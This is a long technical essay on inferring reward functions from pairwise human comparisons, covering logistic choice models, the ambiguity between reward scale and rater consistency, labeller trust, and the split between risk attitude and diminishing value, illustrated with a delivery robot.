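A real study has a finite set of clips, which may not include the midpoints. Comparing two frequencies then shows only which gap is larger. Davidson and Marschak prove that with three options a suitable u exists if the answers satisfy strong stochastic transitivity: when people choose a over b and b over c at least half the time, they choose a over c at least as often as they make either of those choices. But many functions may fit. Suppose u is 0 for the bump and 1 for the pass, and people choose the pass over waiting more often than they choose waiting over the bump. These answers show only that the value of waiting is at least 0 and less than ½.

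This is enough for some decisions but not others. Going ahead is worth 0.5 if the chance of a bump is 50% and 0.95 if it is 5%, so the robot should go in both cases. If the chance is 60%, going ahead is worth 0.4, but waiting might be worth 0.3 or 0.45, so the robot can't tell which action is better.

A learner that assumes the logistic curve gets an exact value for waiting from the same three options, but that precision comes from the assumption. Suppose people choose a pass over waiting 75% of the time and waiting over a bump 95% of the time. Under the logistic curve, the loss from a bump is 2.68 times the gain from a pass. Under the cumulative normal curve, another common choice, the ratio is 2.44. If the chance of a bump is 28%, a robot that uses the logistic curve waits and one that uses the normal curve goes ahead.

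Comparing the pass directly with the bump would help decide between the curves, because the logistic curve predicts that people choose the pass 98.3% of the time and the normal curve predicts 99.0%. But telling those rates apart would take well over a thousand answers.

### Do the gaps add up?

That third comparison is an example of a general check. If the logistic model is right, then for any three options

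log-odds(A over C) = log-odds(A over B) + log-odds(B over C).

Equivalently, the odds multiply. A delivery robot might have three quite different routes, through a courtyard, a corridor or a gallery. If raters choose the courtyard over the corridor 55% of the time, and the corridor over the gallery 55% of the time, the odds in each case are 55 to 45, or about 1.22. Their product is 1.49, so raters should choose the courtyard over the gallery about 60% of the time. If they do, the answers pass the check. With a hundred answers to each query, the standard error is about five percentage points, so a study this small could detect only a large failure.

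Baccelli and Mongin retell an example of Savage's in which the log-odds fail badly to add up. A boy can't decide between a pony and an ordinary bicycle, or between the pony and a better bicycle, but he never hesitates between the two bicycles. Suppose, for illustration, that he chooses the better bicycle over the pony 55% of the time, the pony over the ordinary bicycle 55% of the time, and the better bicycle over the ordinary one 99% of the time. The log-odds for the two choices involving the pony are 0.2 each, which add up to 0.4, but the log-odds for the choice between the bicycles are 4.6.

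A curve much steeper than the logistic could still fit the boy's answers if it gave 55% for a gap of one unit and 99% for a gap of two. But the raters' answers about the routes require 60% for a gap of two, so no single error curve could fit both sets of answers if the same person gave them. The likely explanation is that the bicycles are almost identical, which makes it easy to see that one is better, even if only slightly. The same can happen with robot clips. When two clips show the same path and one robot arrives a second sooner, raters may nearly always choose the faster one, though they hardly care about a second.

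In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) state the requirement exactly. The logistic model can represent a set of choice probabilities if and only if each option can be given a positive number h so that the odds of choosing A over B equal h(A)/h(B) for every pair in the data. The logarithm of h is then the option's value, up to a shift and the factor β. No such numbers exist for the pony and the bicycles, so the model cannot represent those choices.

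If the condition fails, a learner can still fit the model. Pukdee and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, the fitted probabilities are the logistic ones closest to the true ones. Closeness here means Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The learned reward therefore depends on which comparisons the researcher collected.

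The boy's answers show how large this effect can be. Suppose the ordinary bicycle has a reward of 0 and the better one has a reward of 1. If the researcher never compares the pony with the better bicycle, the logistic model fits the other two frequencies exactly and places the pony at 0.04. If the researcher leaves out the comparison between the pony and the ordinary bicycle, the model places the pony at 0.96. Leaving out the comparison between the two bicycles places it at 0.5. The boy's preferences are the same in all three cases, but a system using the first estimate would choose a 50-50 chance of getting him one bicycle or the other over the pony, while a system using the second would choose the pony.

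Learned scores can settle down as data grows even when the logistic model is wrong, so stable scores are not evidence that the model holds. Pukdee and colleagues tested this with two synthetic sets of choice probabilities, one that followed the logistic model and one that broke it, both with the same closest logistic fit. As the number of comparisons grew to 131,072, the learned scores approached the same target in both cases. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell to 2.8 percentage points where the model held, but was still 6.6 points where it did not.

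Pukdee and colleagues also suggest when the logistic model might fail. The model holds if, in each situation, the preferred and rejected options come independently from two separate sources. Writing mainly about language models, they warn that it may fail when someone produces the preferred response by editing the rejected one. A robot designer who makes one clip by slightly altering another may run the same risk, because the two clips are near-copies, like the bicycles.

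### Strength of preference or difficulty of choosing?

The argument for using mistakes to measure strength of preference comes from psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli. Davidson and Marschak cite the field's old adage that "equally often noticed differences are equal" unless people notice them always or never. On this view, a person comparing two rewards is like a person comparing two weights, who makes more mistakes as the weights get closer. The view is more than a convention for assigning numbers because its predictions, such as the quadruple condition, could turn out to be false.

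Baccelli and Mongin reject the view that inconsistent answers show how strongly someone prefers an option. They accept that choice frequencies are genuine data about choices, but point out that the conditions in theorems like Debreu's concern only frequencies. Calling the resulting differences in u strengths of preference adds an interpretation that the theorem does not support. Economists also developed the theory of noisy choice for people who either have no stable ranking of the options or make errors in acting on the one they have. Baccelli and Mongin find it odd to credit such people with an exact ranking of the differences between options.

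They also point out that the utility function in such theorems is unique up to shift and scale only if we assume that choice frequencies reflect differences in utility. We could equally replace u with h = eᵘ and say that the frequencies reflect ratios, since u(a) − u(b) is larger than u(c) − u(d) exactly when h(a)/h(b) is larger than h(c)/h(d). Both accounts fit every answer, so a robot can't tell from the answers which one is right.

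Averaging u and averaging h can lead to different choices in the corridor. If a pass is worth 9 and β is 0.1, the values of u for a pass, waiting and a bump are 0.9, 0 and −1. The average for going ahead is −0.05, which is below the 0 for waiting, so the robot should wait. The corresponding values of h are 2.46, 1 and 0.37. The average for going ahead is then 1.41, which is above the 1 for waiting, so the robot should go. To choose between u and h, the learner has to assume that the same scale governs both a person's mistakes, through its differences, and their attitude to risky options, through its averages.

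Debreu's *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (online edition 2013) derives cardinal utility for lotteries and for noisy choices from the same geometric theorem, but the two derivations could still produce different scales for the same person. Davidson and Marschak state a condition that links the two scales. In the corridor example, it requires that people choose a pass over waiting at least as often as they choose waiting over a bump if and only if they choose an even chance of a pass or a bump over waiting at least half the time. Testing this condition requires asking people to choose between a lottery and waiting.

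The condition could fail because people make mistakes for reasons other than closeness in value. Lapses of attention are the easiest to handle. If people answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, frequencies of 75% and 95% become 72.5% and 90.5%. A learner that ignores the lapses then estimates that a bump is 2.3 times as bad as a pass is good, instead of 2.7 times, and accepts up to a 30% chance of a bump instead of 27%. But the frequencies still depend only on the gap in value, so Debreu's approach would work where the plain logistic formula does not.

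People may also repeat an answer because they remember it. In a pilot study, Davidson and Marschak found that people almost always repeated their earlier choice when they saw the same pair of wagers again, even though the wagers were close in value. The participants' remarks suggested that they remembered what they had chosen, and reversing the order or inserting other questions did not prevent this. One person's choice frequencies may therefore be close to 0 or 1 even when the options are close in value. Researchers can pool answers from many people instead, but then a frequency of 73% might mean that 73% of them firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B.

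Difficulty distorts estimates of preference strength most when it varies between queries, because the same gap in value then produces different choice frequencies, as if each query had its own β. Suppose two clips differ only in how much room the robot leaves a pedestrian, and the camera angle makes the distance hard to judge. Raters who care strongly about clearance might choose the safer clip only 55% of the time, but might have chosen it 95% of the time with a view from above. A learner that assumes one β for all queries would infer from the 55% that clearance hardly matters to them.

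## Can the size of a reward be separated from the consistency of the person answering?

Suppose two people judge robot clips by two features, metres of progress and seconds within arm's reach of a pedestrian. The first has weights of (2, −1) and answers with β = 1. The second has weights of (1, −0.5) and answers with β = 2. If clip A covers one more metre than clip B but also spends one more second within reach, A is better by 2 − 1 = 1 for the first person and by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the second. Multiplying by β gives log-odds of 1 in both cases, so each of them chooses A about 73% of the time. The same is true of every other pair of clips, because the log-odds are

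βw · (φ(A) − φ(B)),

and βw is (2, −1) for both people.

A learner that sees only the answers can't tell whether someone cares a lot and answers carelessly, or cares half as much and answers more carefully. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, describe the same problem in inferring players' payoffs from how they play a game.

Collecting more answers doesn't help. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, shows this with Fisher information, which measures how strongly the probability of an answer responds to small changes in the unknown quantities. For a query with a gap in value of Δ, and p the probability of choosing the better option, the information about Δ and β is p(1 − p) times the matrix

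[β², βΔ; βΔ, Δ²].

The matrix's determinant is β²Δ² − (βΔ)² = 0, so Δ and β can always change together in some direction without affecting the answers, such as when Δ rises by 1% and β falls by 1%. Collecting a thousand answers multiplies the matrix by a thousand, but its determinant is still zero.

### Choosing a unit

Engineers usually settle on one of the candidates by fixing the size of either β or the weights. For the two people above, three common conventions give the following results:

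| Convention | Weights | β |
|---|---|---|
| β is 1 | (2, −1) | 1 |
| The weights, as a vector, have length one | (0.89, −0.45) | 2.24 |
| The sizes of the weights add up to one | (0.67, −0.33) | 3 |

Every row has the same product and so predicts the same answers. Choosing a row is a choice of units, like metres or feet, so we learn no more about either person from a β of 3 in the last row than from a β of 1 in the first.

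Researchers can adopt the first convention without noticing, because leaving β out of the formula amounts to setting it to 1. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that earlier work often does this. Virk and colleagues fix the length of the weights. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) use comparisons to adapt language models to individual users, and they make the weights sum to one.

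Shen and colleagues also require every weight to be zero or more. This is an assumption about the user, since it excludes anyone who dislikes something the designer took to be good. Requiring the weights to sum to one excludes only a user who cares about none of the features.

Some papers describe a convention of this kind as a way to recover a person's consistency, which can be misleading. Virk and colleagues assume that the true weights have a known length, and estimate both the weights and the temperature, which is 1/β. Their analysis shows that if the assumed length is wrong, the estimated weights still point in the right direction, but the temperature is wrong by the same factor as the length. For example, if the true length is 5 and the true temperature is 2, assuming a length of 1 gives a temperature of 0.4, which makes the players appear five times as consistent as they are.

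A convention can also make β depend on which clips the researcher used. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shifts the rewards to an average of zero and scales them so that their root-mean-square, a measure of spread, is one. Suppose four clips have rewards of −1, −1, 1 and 1, which already meet this standard, and a rater answers with β = 1. The researcher then adds two clips with rewards of −5 and 5. The root-mean-square is now 3, so the researcher divides every reward by 3 and the rater's β rises to 3, though their answers about the original four clips haven't changed. Values of β from two studies are comparable only if the studies measure reward in the same unit.

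Setting a meaningful unit for the reward requires information from outside the comparisons, such as payments or anchors. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses two anchors per response to remove a similar ambiguity between reward and noise.

### When the unit matters

If one person answers all the queries with a constant β, and the robot uses the reward only to rank its options, any of these conventions will do, because rescaling a reward doesn't change which option is best.

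The size of the reward matters once the engineer adds the reward to something else. Suppose a faster route covers one more metre, spends no extra time near pedestrians, and uses battery charge for which the engineer subtracts 1.5. With weights of (2, −1), the extra metre is worth 2 and the robot should take the faster route. With weights of (1, −0.5), it is worth 1 and the robot should not. The comparisons fit both rewards equally well, so somebody has to decide how much a metre is worth on the same scale as the penalty before 1.5 can be called modest or severe. Training methods that add a bonus for varied behaviour have the same problem, because doubling the reward halves the relative weight of the bonus.

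### Several labellers

A study with many raters must also account for differences in their consistency, which can be large. Xing reanalysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so Xing knew the true gap in every query and could fit a β for each person. The fitted values ranged from 0.45 to 2.70, a factor of six. Judging angles is a perceptual task with a right answer, but raters of robot clips may well differ as much.

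Ignoring these differences between raters distorts the ratios between gaps in value. Suppose a quick pass is worth 1, waiting 0 and a bump −2. Half of the raters have β = 0.5 and the other half have β = 5. Together they choose the pass over waiting 80.8% of the time and waiting over the bump 86.6% of the time. A learner that assumes one β for everybody converts these frequencies to log-odds of 1.44 and 1.86, and concludes that the bump is only 1.3 times as bad as the pass is good, when it is twice as bad. The robot would then accept up to a 44% chance of a bump instead of 33%. The error arises because the raters with β = 5 already choose the better option nearly every time when the gap is 1, so widening the gap to 2 hardly changes their answers.

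If the raters share a reward, the learner can do better by estimating how their βs compare. Suppose Ana chooses clip A over clip B 73% of the time and Ben does so 88% of the time. Their log-odds are about 1 and 2. The gap in value is the same for both, so Ben's β is twice Ana's. Yamagata, Oberkofler and colleagues (2024), in *Relatively Rational*, show that when people share utilities, their choices identify the ratios between their βs without extra calibration data. The overall size stays unknown, since doubling both βs and halving the reward would predict the same choices.

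The assumption that Ana and Ben share a reward is essential here, because the same answers would arise if both were equally consistent and Ben cared twice as much about everything. This makes no difference for a robot that serves only one of them, but it matters for a robot that has to add up their interests. If Ben does care twice as much, his wishes should count for twice as much.

Estimating the ratio also requires some overlap in what people judge. Suppose a pass is worth 1, waiting 0 and a bump −1. Ana, with β = 1, compares only the pass with waiting, and Ben, with β = 2, compares only waiting with the bump. Their log-odds are again 1 and 2. Ben could be twice as consistent as Ana, or they could be equally consistent and the bump twice as bad as the pass is good. No number of further answers to these two queries would show which is true.

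Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, prove a theorem that states how much overlap is enough. They give each labeller k a trust value αₖ, which plays the role of β but may be negative. A labeller with negative trust tends to choose the worse option. The theorem has two conditions, both of which ignore labellers whose trust is zero:

- The comparisons connect every trajectory to every other, directly or through other trajectories.
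- Shared queries connect every labeller to every other, directly or through other labellers. A shared query counts only if its two trajectories differ in reward.

If both conditions hold, any other reward R′ and trust values α′ that predict the same answers must satisfy

R′ = aR + b and α′ₖ = αₖ/a for every labeller k,

for some number b and some number a other than zero.

When two labellers answer the same query, the ratio of their log-odds equals the ratio of their trust values. Multiplying these ratios along the chain of shared queries gives the ratio for any two labellers. Dividing each labeller's log-odds by their relative trust puts all the reward gaps on one scale, and the chain of trajectories then joins the gaps into a single reward, determined up to the shift b and the scale a.

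Because trust can be negative, a can be too. Setting a = −1 reverses the sign of every reward and every trust value but leaves the predicted answers unchanged. So three honest labellers and one who always answers backwards produce the same data as one honest labeller and three who always answer backwards would if the true reward were reversed. A robot trained on a reward with the wrong sign would seek out whatever people most want it to avoid. Hosseini and colleagues fix the largest absolute trust value at 1, which removes the ambiguity of scale but not of sign.

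They resolve the sign by assuming that reliable labellers outnumber adversarial ones. The learner starts with a reward of zero everywhere and equal trust in every labeller, so the first update follows the majority, and later updates reinforce that direction. In simulations with three reliable labellers and one adversarial one, this recovered the correct sign in all 200 runs, while a learner that started from a large random reward did so in only 36% of them. With one reliable labeller and three adversarial ones, starting from zero got the sign wrong every time. The rule is sensible if most labellers understood the instructions, but it would fail if, for example, a confusing interface led most of them to press the wrong button.

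In Hosseini and colleagues' robot simulations, no two labellers judged the same pair, so the second condition fails. They argue that a shared reward model still links the labellers during training, but say that this is not an identifiability result. If the shared reward is a weighted sum of features, however, two labellers' βs can be compared even when they have no query in common. Suppose Ana's queries cover every direction in which the weights could vary, so that her answers determine βw for her, perhaps (2, −1). If Ben's queries also cover every direction and his answers give (4, −2), his β is twice hers. If his answers gave (4, −1) instead, no pair of βs could reconcile them with Ana's, so the comparison also tests the assumption of a shared reward.

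Without such a test, a learner may mistake disagreement for carelessness. Suppose four raters care only about speed, a fifth cares only about clearance, and the queries vary the two independently. The fifth rater's answers are then unrelated to the reward that the learner infers from the other four. However consistent those answers are, the learner will give the fifth rater a trust value near zero, the same as it would give somebody who clicks at random.

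A different model of carelessness does allow a partial separation. Shejole and colleagues describe Crowd-BT, an earlier model in which a worker gives an ordinary logistic answer with probability q and the reverse of one with probability 1 − q. The chance of choosing the better option is

qσ(Δ) + (1 − q)σ(−Δ).

As the gap Δ grows, the probability that the worker picks the option with the higher reward approaches q. A worker with q = 0.9 never exceeds 90%, and changing the size of the reward could not produce that ceiling. For small gaps, the formula is close to ½ + (2q − 1)Δ/4, so the worker's quality again only multiplies the reward. The learner can therefore estimate q only if some of the queries are easy, with large gaps. Even then, it has not measured the size of the reward, because the formula assumes β = 1 inside σ.

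### Different kinds of feedback

One person may be consistent in one task and erratic in another. Comparisons are usually easier to give than demonstrations, so they should have a higher β. A robot that learns from both and assumes the same β for each will take clumsy movements in a demonstration as evidence about what the person wants.

To study how much this matters, Ghosal and colleagues measured β in a calibration phase, in which the person gives feedback according to a reward function the researchers already know. Since the gaps in value are known, the frequency of mistakes determines β. In simulation, they used four randomly chosen calibration rewards with five queries each, then used five queries to learn a new reward. The tasks were small grid worlds in which the reward depended on the colours of the squares. When the simulated person made many mistakes, the fitted β gave much better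 results than the default of 1 and nearly as good as the true β.

They also found that setting β too high does more harm than setting it too low. Suppose a learner considers only two rewards, one under which clip A is better by 1 and one under which clip B is better by 1, and treats them as equally likely at first. Three of five answers favour A and two favour B. With β = 1, the learner becomes 73% confident in the first reward. With β = 5, it becomes more than 99% confident, even though a person with that β would almost never split their answers three to two.

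Ghosal and colleagues prove that when the person chooses a worse option, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. They also prove that when the person never makes mistakes, the true reward has the highest likelihood at any assumed β, so a value that is too low makes the learner less confident but doesn't make it favor a different reward. This asymmetry depends on the candidate rewards having a fixed size. A learner that could freely shrink all its rewards would compensate for a β set too high, but their learner chose from a list of 1,000 rewards.

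A low guess for β is not always safe, however. When the robot can choose which kind of feedback to request, it uses β to predict which will be most informative. In one simulation, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for interventions in which the person stops the robot. A robot that assumed 1 throughout underestimated how informative comparisons would be, and much of its loss in performance came from choosing poor queries. Even when β is the same for all kinds of feedback, the best choice depends on its value. Demonstrations were the most informative when people were very consistent, but comparisons were better when people made many mistakes, because a demonstration chosen almost at random from all possible trajectories usually reveals little.

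The user study had only seven participants. Each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five rewards, and the researchers estimated β from four of the rewards before testing on the fifth. They deliberately made demonstrating difficult by using controls that slipped. Fitting β improved what the robot learned from demonstrations, and helped most when the robot chose between the two kinds of feedback. It made little difference for comparisons alone, because people answered them almost perfectly. The study therefore gives no strong reason to fit β in a project that uses only easy comparisons.

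Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes researchers can "incept" a reward into somebody's head, and that this may be difficult in some settings. Calibration measures β, which is how consistently people respond to a one-point gap in an assigned reward. Applying this β to people's own preferences also assumes that they respond equally consistently to a gap of the same size in what they actually want, but the original question was how to determine what counts as the same size. The user study could not test this assumption, because the reward to be recovered was also one of the five that the researchers had chosen.

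The fitted β may not carry over from one assigned reward to another. In simulations of people who were overly optimistic about outcomes, the best-fitting β varied considerably with the reward, and fitting it was no better than using the default. It varied much less in simulations of short-sighted people, where fitting it generally helped.

A later test partly supports the preference for low guesses. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simulated demonstrators at four levels of β and trained a learner on each, with the learner assuming each of the four levels in turn. With few demonstrations, the learner did best when it assumed a β below the true one, but this advantage faded as the number of demonstrations grew. The test used grid worlds and no comparisons, so it bears only indirectly on pairwise queries.

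### When consistency changes from query to query

So far, an unknown β has left only the size of the reward undetermined. If β can differ between queries, the answers determine much less about the reward. Suppose that in the narrow corridor a pass is worth 11, waiting 0 and a bump −10, and that people answer all three possible queries with β = 0.1. The table shows their log-odds and the values of β that would produce the same answers if a pass were worth 9 or 1,000.

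| Query | Log-odds | β if a pass is worth 11 | β if a pass is worth 9 | β if a pass is worth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass over waiting | 1.1 | 0.100 | 0.122 | 0.001 |
| Waiting over a bump | 1.0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Pass over a bump | 2.1 | 0.100 | 0.111 | 0.002 |

Each β is the log-odds divided by the gap in value. Xing proves that any set of values that puts the options in the order of the observed majorities fits the answers exactly, if each query can have its own β. The frequencies then provide only ordinal information, just as error-free answers do. The columns for 11 and 9 are the most worrying, because those two values lead to opposite decisions. β has to vary by only about a fifth to hide the difference, much less than the sixfold variation between people in the bar experiment.

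The log-odds in the table add up correctly, so the usual check for a logistic model would not reject a pass worth 9. Passing the check is still some evidence that β is constant, because it would be a coincidence for β to vary in just the way that keeps the log-odds additive. Other distortions always pass. Raters may have a default tendency to favour certain options whatever their value, such as clips in which the robot moves in a familiar way. If this tendency adds the same amount to an option's log-odds in every query, the learner counts it as reward. In the bar experiment, each additional second that people spent looking at one bar instead of the other went with a rise of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, nearly as much as one full step in accuracy, although people may also look longer at what they are about to choose. Xing shows that if default tendencies can also differ freely between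 queries, any reward fits the answers, including one that ranks the options backwards.

A learner that ignores variation in β can get the ranking wrong even if there are no defaults and the majority is right in every query. Xing gives an example with three options, which could be routes worth 2, 1 and 0. Suppose raters choose the best route over each of the others 60% of the time, perhaps because its advantages are hard to see on video, and choose the middle route over the worst 88% of the time. If the three queries are equally common, the logistic model with a single β ranks the middle route first, because its clear win over the worst route outweighs its narrow loss to the best.

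It is unclear how often real preference data look like this. Xing examined 15,001 votes on 32 language models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies. About 4.2% of the vote-weighted variation in the log-odds could not be reproduced by any single set of scores, compared with 2.5% expected by chance. The excess is statistically significant but small, and Xing notes that it could also arise because the votes combine many people and many questions.

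A learner must restrict how β varies to recover more than the order of the options. *RLHF-Blender* (2023), which presents software for collecting several kinds of feedback, suggests that β may depend on the task, the kind of feedback, the user and the stage of training. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) proposes making β a function of the robot's state, but its results are only preliminary. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) sets β for each comparison according to how reliable the answer is likely to be. This gives less weight to doubtful answers, but the estimate of reliability must come from something other than the choices.

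Response times are one possible way to separate the size of a reward from the consistency of the person answering. In the bar experiment, a single choice carried almost no information about the size of the gap, but the time it took carried some. The average response time fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest gaps. However, a slow answer to a robot query might mean either that the clips are close in value or that the difference is hard to see, and the learner needs to tell these two cases apart.

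Another approach is to group the queries. Suppose β depends only on whether the camera filmed from the side or from above. The two camera angles then correspond to the two labellers in Hosseini and colleagues' theorem, and showing some of the same pairs from both angles reveals the ratio of their βs. This works only if the side view makes every feature equally hard to judge. If it hides clearance but shows speed clearly, raters may answer every side-view query as if their weight on clearance were a fifth of its true size. Their log-odds would still add up, so only the view from above would reveal the mistake.

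## Does a curved utility show caution about risk or diminishing value?

To infer the size of a preference from people's mistakes, a learner needs a model of why they make them. It can also infer the size from choices between lotteries. Suppose someone wants the robot to go ahead in the narrow corridor, where a pass and a bump are equally likely, rather than wait. On the scale that governs this person's risky choices, a pass must then be better than waiting by more than a bump is worse than waiting. If the person never makes mistakes, one answer establishes this.

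John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, proved in the 1940s how much a complete set of such choices reveals. Economists have argued ever since about what the resulting utility scale measures.

### What choices between lotteries fix

In its usual modern form, the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem requires four things of a person's preferences:

- Given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent (completeness).
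- If they like A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, they like A at least as much as C (transitivity).
- If they prefer A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to them as B (continuity).
- If they prefer A to B, they also prefer a chance p of A, and otherwise C, to the same chance p of B, and otherwise C (independence).

Continuity rules out refusing even the tiniest chance of a collision in exchange for a faster delivery. Independence requires that a choice between two options not depend on outcomes they share. Suppose a lift might be out of order, in which case the robot will use the ramp whatever the person chose. The person's preference about what the robot does if the lift works should not depend on what they think of the ramp.

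Baccelli and Mongin divide the theorem's conclusion into two parts. The first is that a utility function u exists such that the person prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The second is that u is almost unique. Another function u′ gives the same ranking through its expected value if and only if

u′ = au + b, with a greater than zero.

Choices between lotteries determine u up to a shift and a positive scale, so they fix its curvature. Suppose a delivery robot can save its user up to 16 minutes by taking a better route. We can choose the shift and scale so that u(0) = 0 and u(16) = 4. We then look for the probability p at which the user is indifferent between saving 4 minutes for certain and a gamble that saves 16 minutes with probability p and otherwise none. An experimenter can find p with ordinary pairwise comparisons, raising it whenever the user picks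 the sure saving and lowering it whenever they pick the gamble. If p is ½, then u(4) = ½ × 4 = 2. If the same procedure gives ¾ for a sure saving of 9 minutes, then u(9) = 3. These points lie on the curve u(x) = √x. If u were a straight line, p would have been ¼ for 4 minutes, and no shift or scaling can turn a straight line into √x.

The certainty equivalent of a lottery is the sure amount that a person finds just as good. An even chance of saving 0 or 16 minutes has an expected utility of ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2. Saving 4 minutes for certain has the same utility, √4 = 2, so the certainty equivalent is 4 minutes. The gamble saves 8 minutes on average, so the user would give up as much as 4 minutes of average saving to avoid the uncertainty. Economists call this difference the risk premium.

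Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt introduced a standard measure of curvature at a single point:

r(x) = −u″(x)/u′(x),

where u′ is the slope of the utility function and u″ is the rate at which the slope changes. Shifting or rescaling u leaves r the same. For the square root, r(x) = 1/(2x). Pratt showed that the premium for a small risk that is fair on average is about r(x) times half the variance. An even chance of 9 or 11 minutes has a variance of 1, so at 10 minutes the premium is about 0.05 × ½ = 0.025 minutes, or a second and a half. The approximation is poor for large risks. For the gamble between 0 and 16 minutes it gives a premium of 2 minutes, when the true premium is 4.

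### Several explanations for one curve

The user might have no particular dislike of risk, even though economists usually call someone with this utility function risk-averse. *Relative Risk Aversion* (Dyer and Sarin, 1981) gives the example of a person who is indifferent between three oranges for certain and an even chance of eight oranges or none. If going from none to three is worth as much to this person as going from three to eight, the decreasing value of extra oranges explains the indifference without any dislike of risk.

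To separate the two explanations, we can write utility as a composition,

u(x) = g(v(x)).

Here v is riskless value, which measures how much an outcome is worth when no chance is involved, and g describes the person's attitude to risk. If g is a straight line, the person judges a lottery by its average riskless value. If g bends downwards, they are cautious about risk and value the lottery at less than that average.

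Under reading A, the delivery robot's user values the first minutes saved most, so v(x) = √x, and g adds no caution. Under reading B, every minute is worth the same to the user, so v(x) = x, and all the curvature comes from a cautious g. Under reading C, which is less obvious, the value of extra minutes falls very quickly, but the user somewhat likes to gamble.

| Reading | v(x) | g(v) | Value of going from 0 to 4 minutes | Value of going from 4 to 16 minutes | Point halfway in value between 0 and 16 |
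|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | √x | v | 2 | 2 | 4 minutes |
| B | x | √v | 4 | 12 | 8 minutes |
| C | fourth root of x | v² | 1.41 | 0.59 | 1 minute |

In every row g(v(x)) is √x, so all three readings predict the same choice between any two lotteries over minutes. They differ in riskless value. The step from 4 to 16 minutes is worth as much as the step from 0 to 4 under A, three times as much under B, and less than half as much under C.

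Many other such readings are possible, because for any increasing v we can define g so that it turns v(x), the value of x minutes, into √x. Choices between lotteries therefore reveal only how v orders the outcomes.

Baccelli argues in a later note that even a purely ordinal utility function implies some ranking of differences, though an incomplete one. For instance, going from 0 to 16 minutes must be a bigger improvement than going from 0 to 4, because it includes that improvement and the further one from 4 to 16. But order alone cannot show whether the step from 0 to 4 is bigger than the step from 4 to 16, because the two don't overlap.

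Dyer and Sarin split the Arrow-Pratt measure to match. They define m(x) = −v″(x)/v′(x), which measures how quickly extra units lose value, and apply the same formula to g to get a measure of caution, r_g. Then

r(x) = m(x) + v′(x) r_g(v(x)).

For the delivery robot's user, the usual measure of risk aversion, r, is 0.125 at 4 minutes. Under reading A, all of it comes from diminishing value, m, and under reading B, all of it comes from caution about risk. Under reading C, m is 0.1875, and a liking for risk reduces r by 0.0625. A person can be risk-averse by the usual measure and still like risk once we account for how they value the outcomes.

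Dyer and Sarin also give a test that needs no calculus, which compares the certainty equivalent of a 50-50 lottery between two outcomes with the point halfway between them in riskless value. If the halfway point is higher, the person is cautious relative to their own values. In this example, the certainty equivalent is 4 minutes under every reading, but the halfway point is 4, 8 or 1 minutes, depending on the reading. The test works only if somebody can find the halfway point without using a lottery.

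A robot that has learned u from lotteries over minutes can choose between routes for this one user whichever reading is right. The difference matters when the robot divides its time between users. Suppose it can make only one of two detours. One would save Ana 4 minutes on a day when she would otherwise save none, and the other would save Ben 12 minutes on top of the 4 he already saves. If Ana and Ben value time in the same way, the detours are equally good under reading A, but Ben's is three times as good under reading B. Dyer and Sarin expect separating caution about risk from diminishing value to be useful in group decisions and in combining the preferences of several experts.

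The distinction may also matter when the robot takes on a new task. If reading B is right, an engineer might try applying the same risk-averse g to spilled drinks or late parcels. Under reading A, the curve describes the value of minutes, so the engineer has no risk aversion to carry over.

### When a robot averages the wrong scale

Most preference-based learning begins with trajectories whose outcomes are certain. Suppose reading B describes the user, and the robot's designers show pairs of clips in which each delivery saves a definite number of minutes. Error-free answers would reveal only that the user prefers to save more minutes. To learn more, the designers must rely on the user's mistakes and assume which scale they follow. The table gives the logistic choice probabilities if mistakes follow v (β = 0.25) and if they follow u (β = 0.5).

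| Choice between sure outcomes | Mistakes follow v | Mistakes follow u |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes over 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 16 minutes over 4 | 95% | 73% |

If mistakes follow v, the log-odds are 1 and 3, and the learner fits a value function proportional to minutes, which is correct for this user's riskless value. The robot then has to choose between saving 5 minutes for certain and an even chance of saving 0 or 16. Following the usual method, it maximises the expected learned value, so it takes the gamble, which averages 8 minutes. The user would rather have the 5 minutes, since √5 is about 2.24 and the gamble's expected utility is only 2. The robot makes the same error whenever the sure saving is between 4 and 8 minutes.

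The error comes from averaging the learned values, which treats g as a straight line. The values are already correct, so more clips would not help.

If the user's mistakes follow u instead, the log-odds are equal and the learner infers a square root. It would be wrong to read that curve as riskless value, because the user values every minute equally. The robot would still choose correctly, because the square root is the right quantity to average.

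A lot of data on choices between sure outcomes could show which of the two columns is closer to the truth, but an engineer would still have to assume that the same curve applies to the user's choices between lotteries.

Some designs exclude reading A. If the reward is a weighted sum of features and one feature is minutes saved, the learned value of time is a straight line whatever the answers are. Adding a square-root feature to each step does not fix this, because a curve in the total cannot in general be written as a sum of rewards for separate steps. For example, a route that saves 9 minutes on its first leg and 16 on its second saves 25 in total. The square root of the total is 5, but the square roots for the two legs add up to 7.

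### The dispute over riskless value

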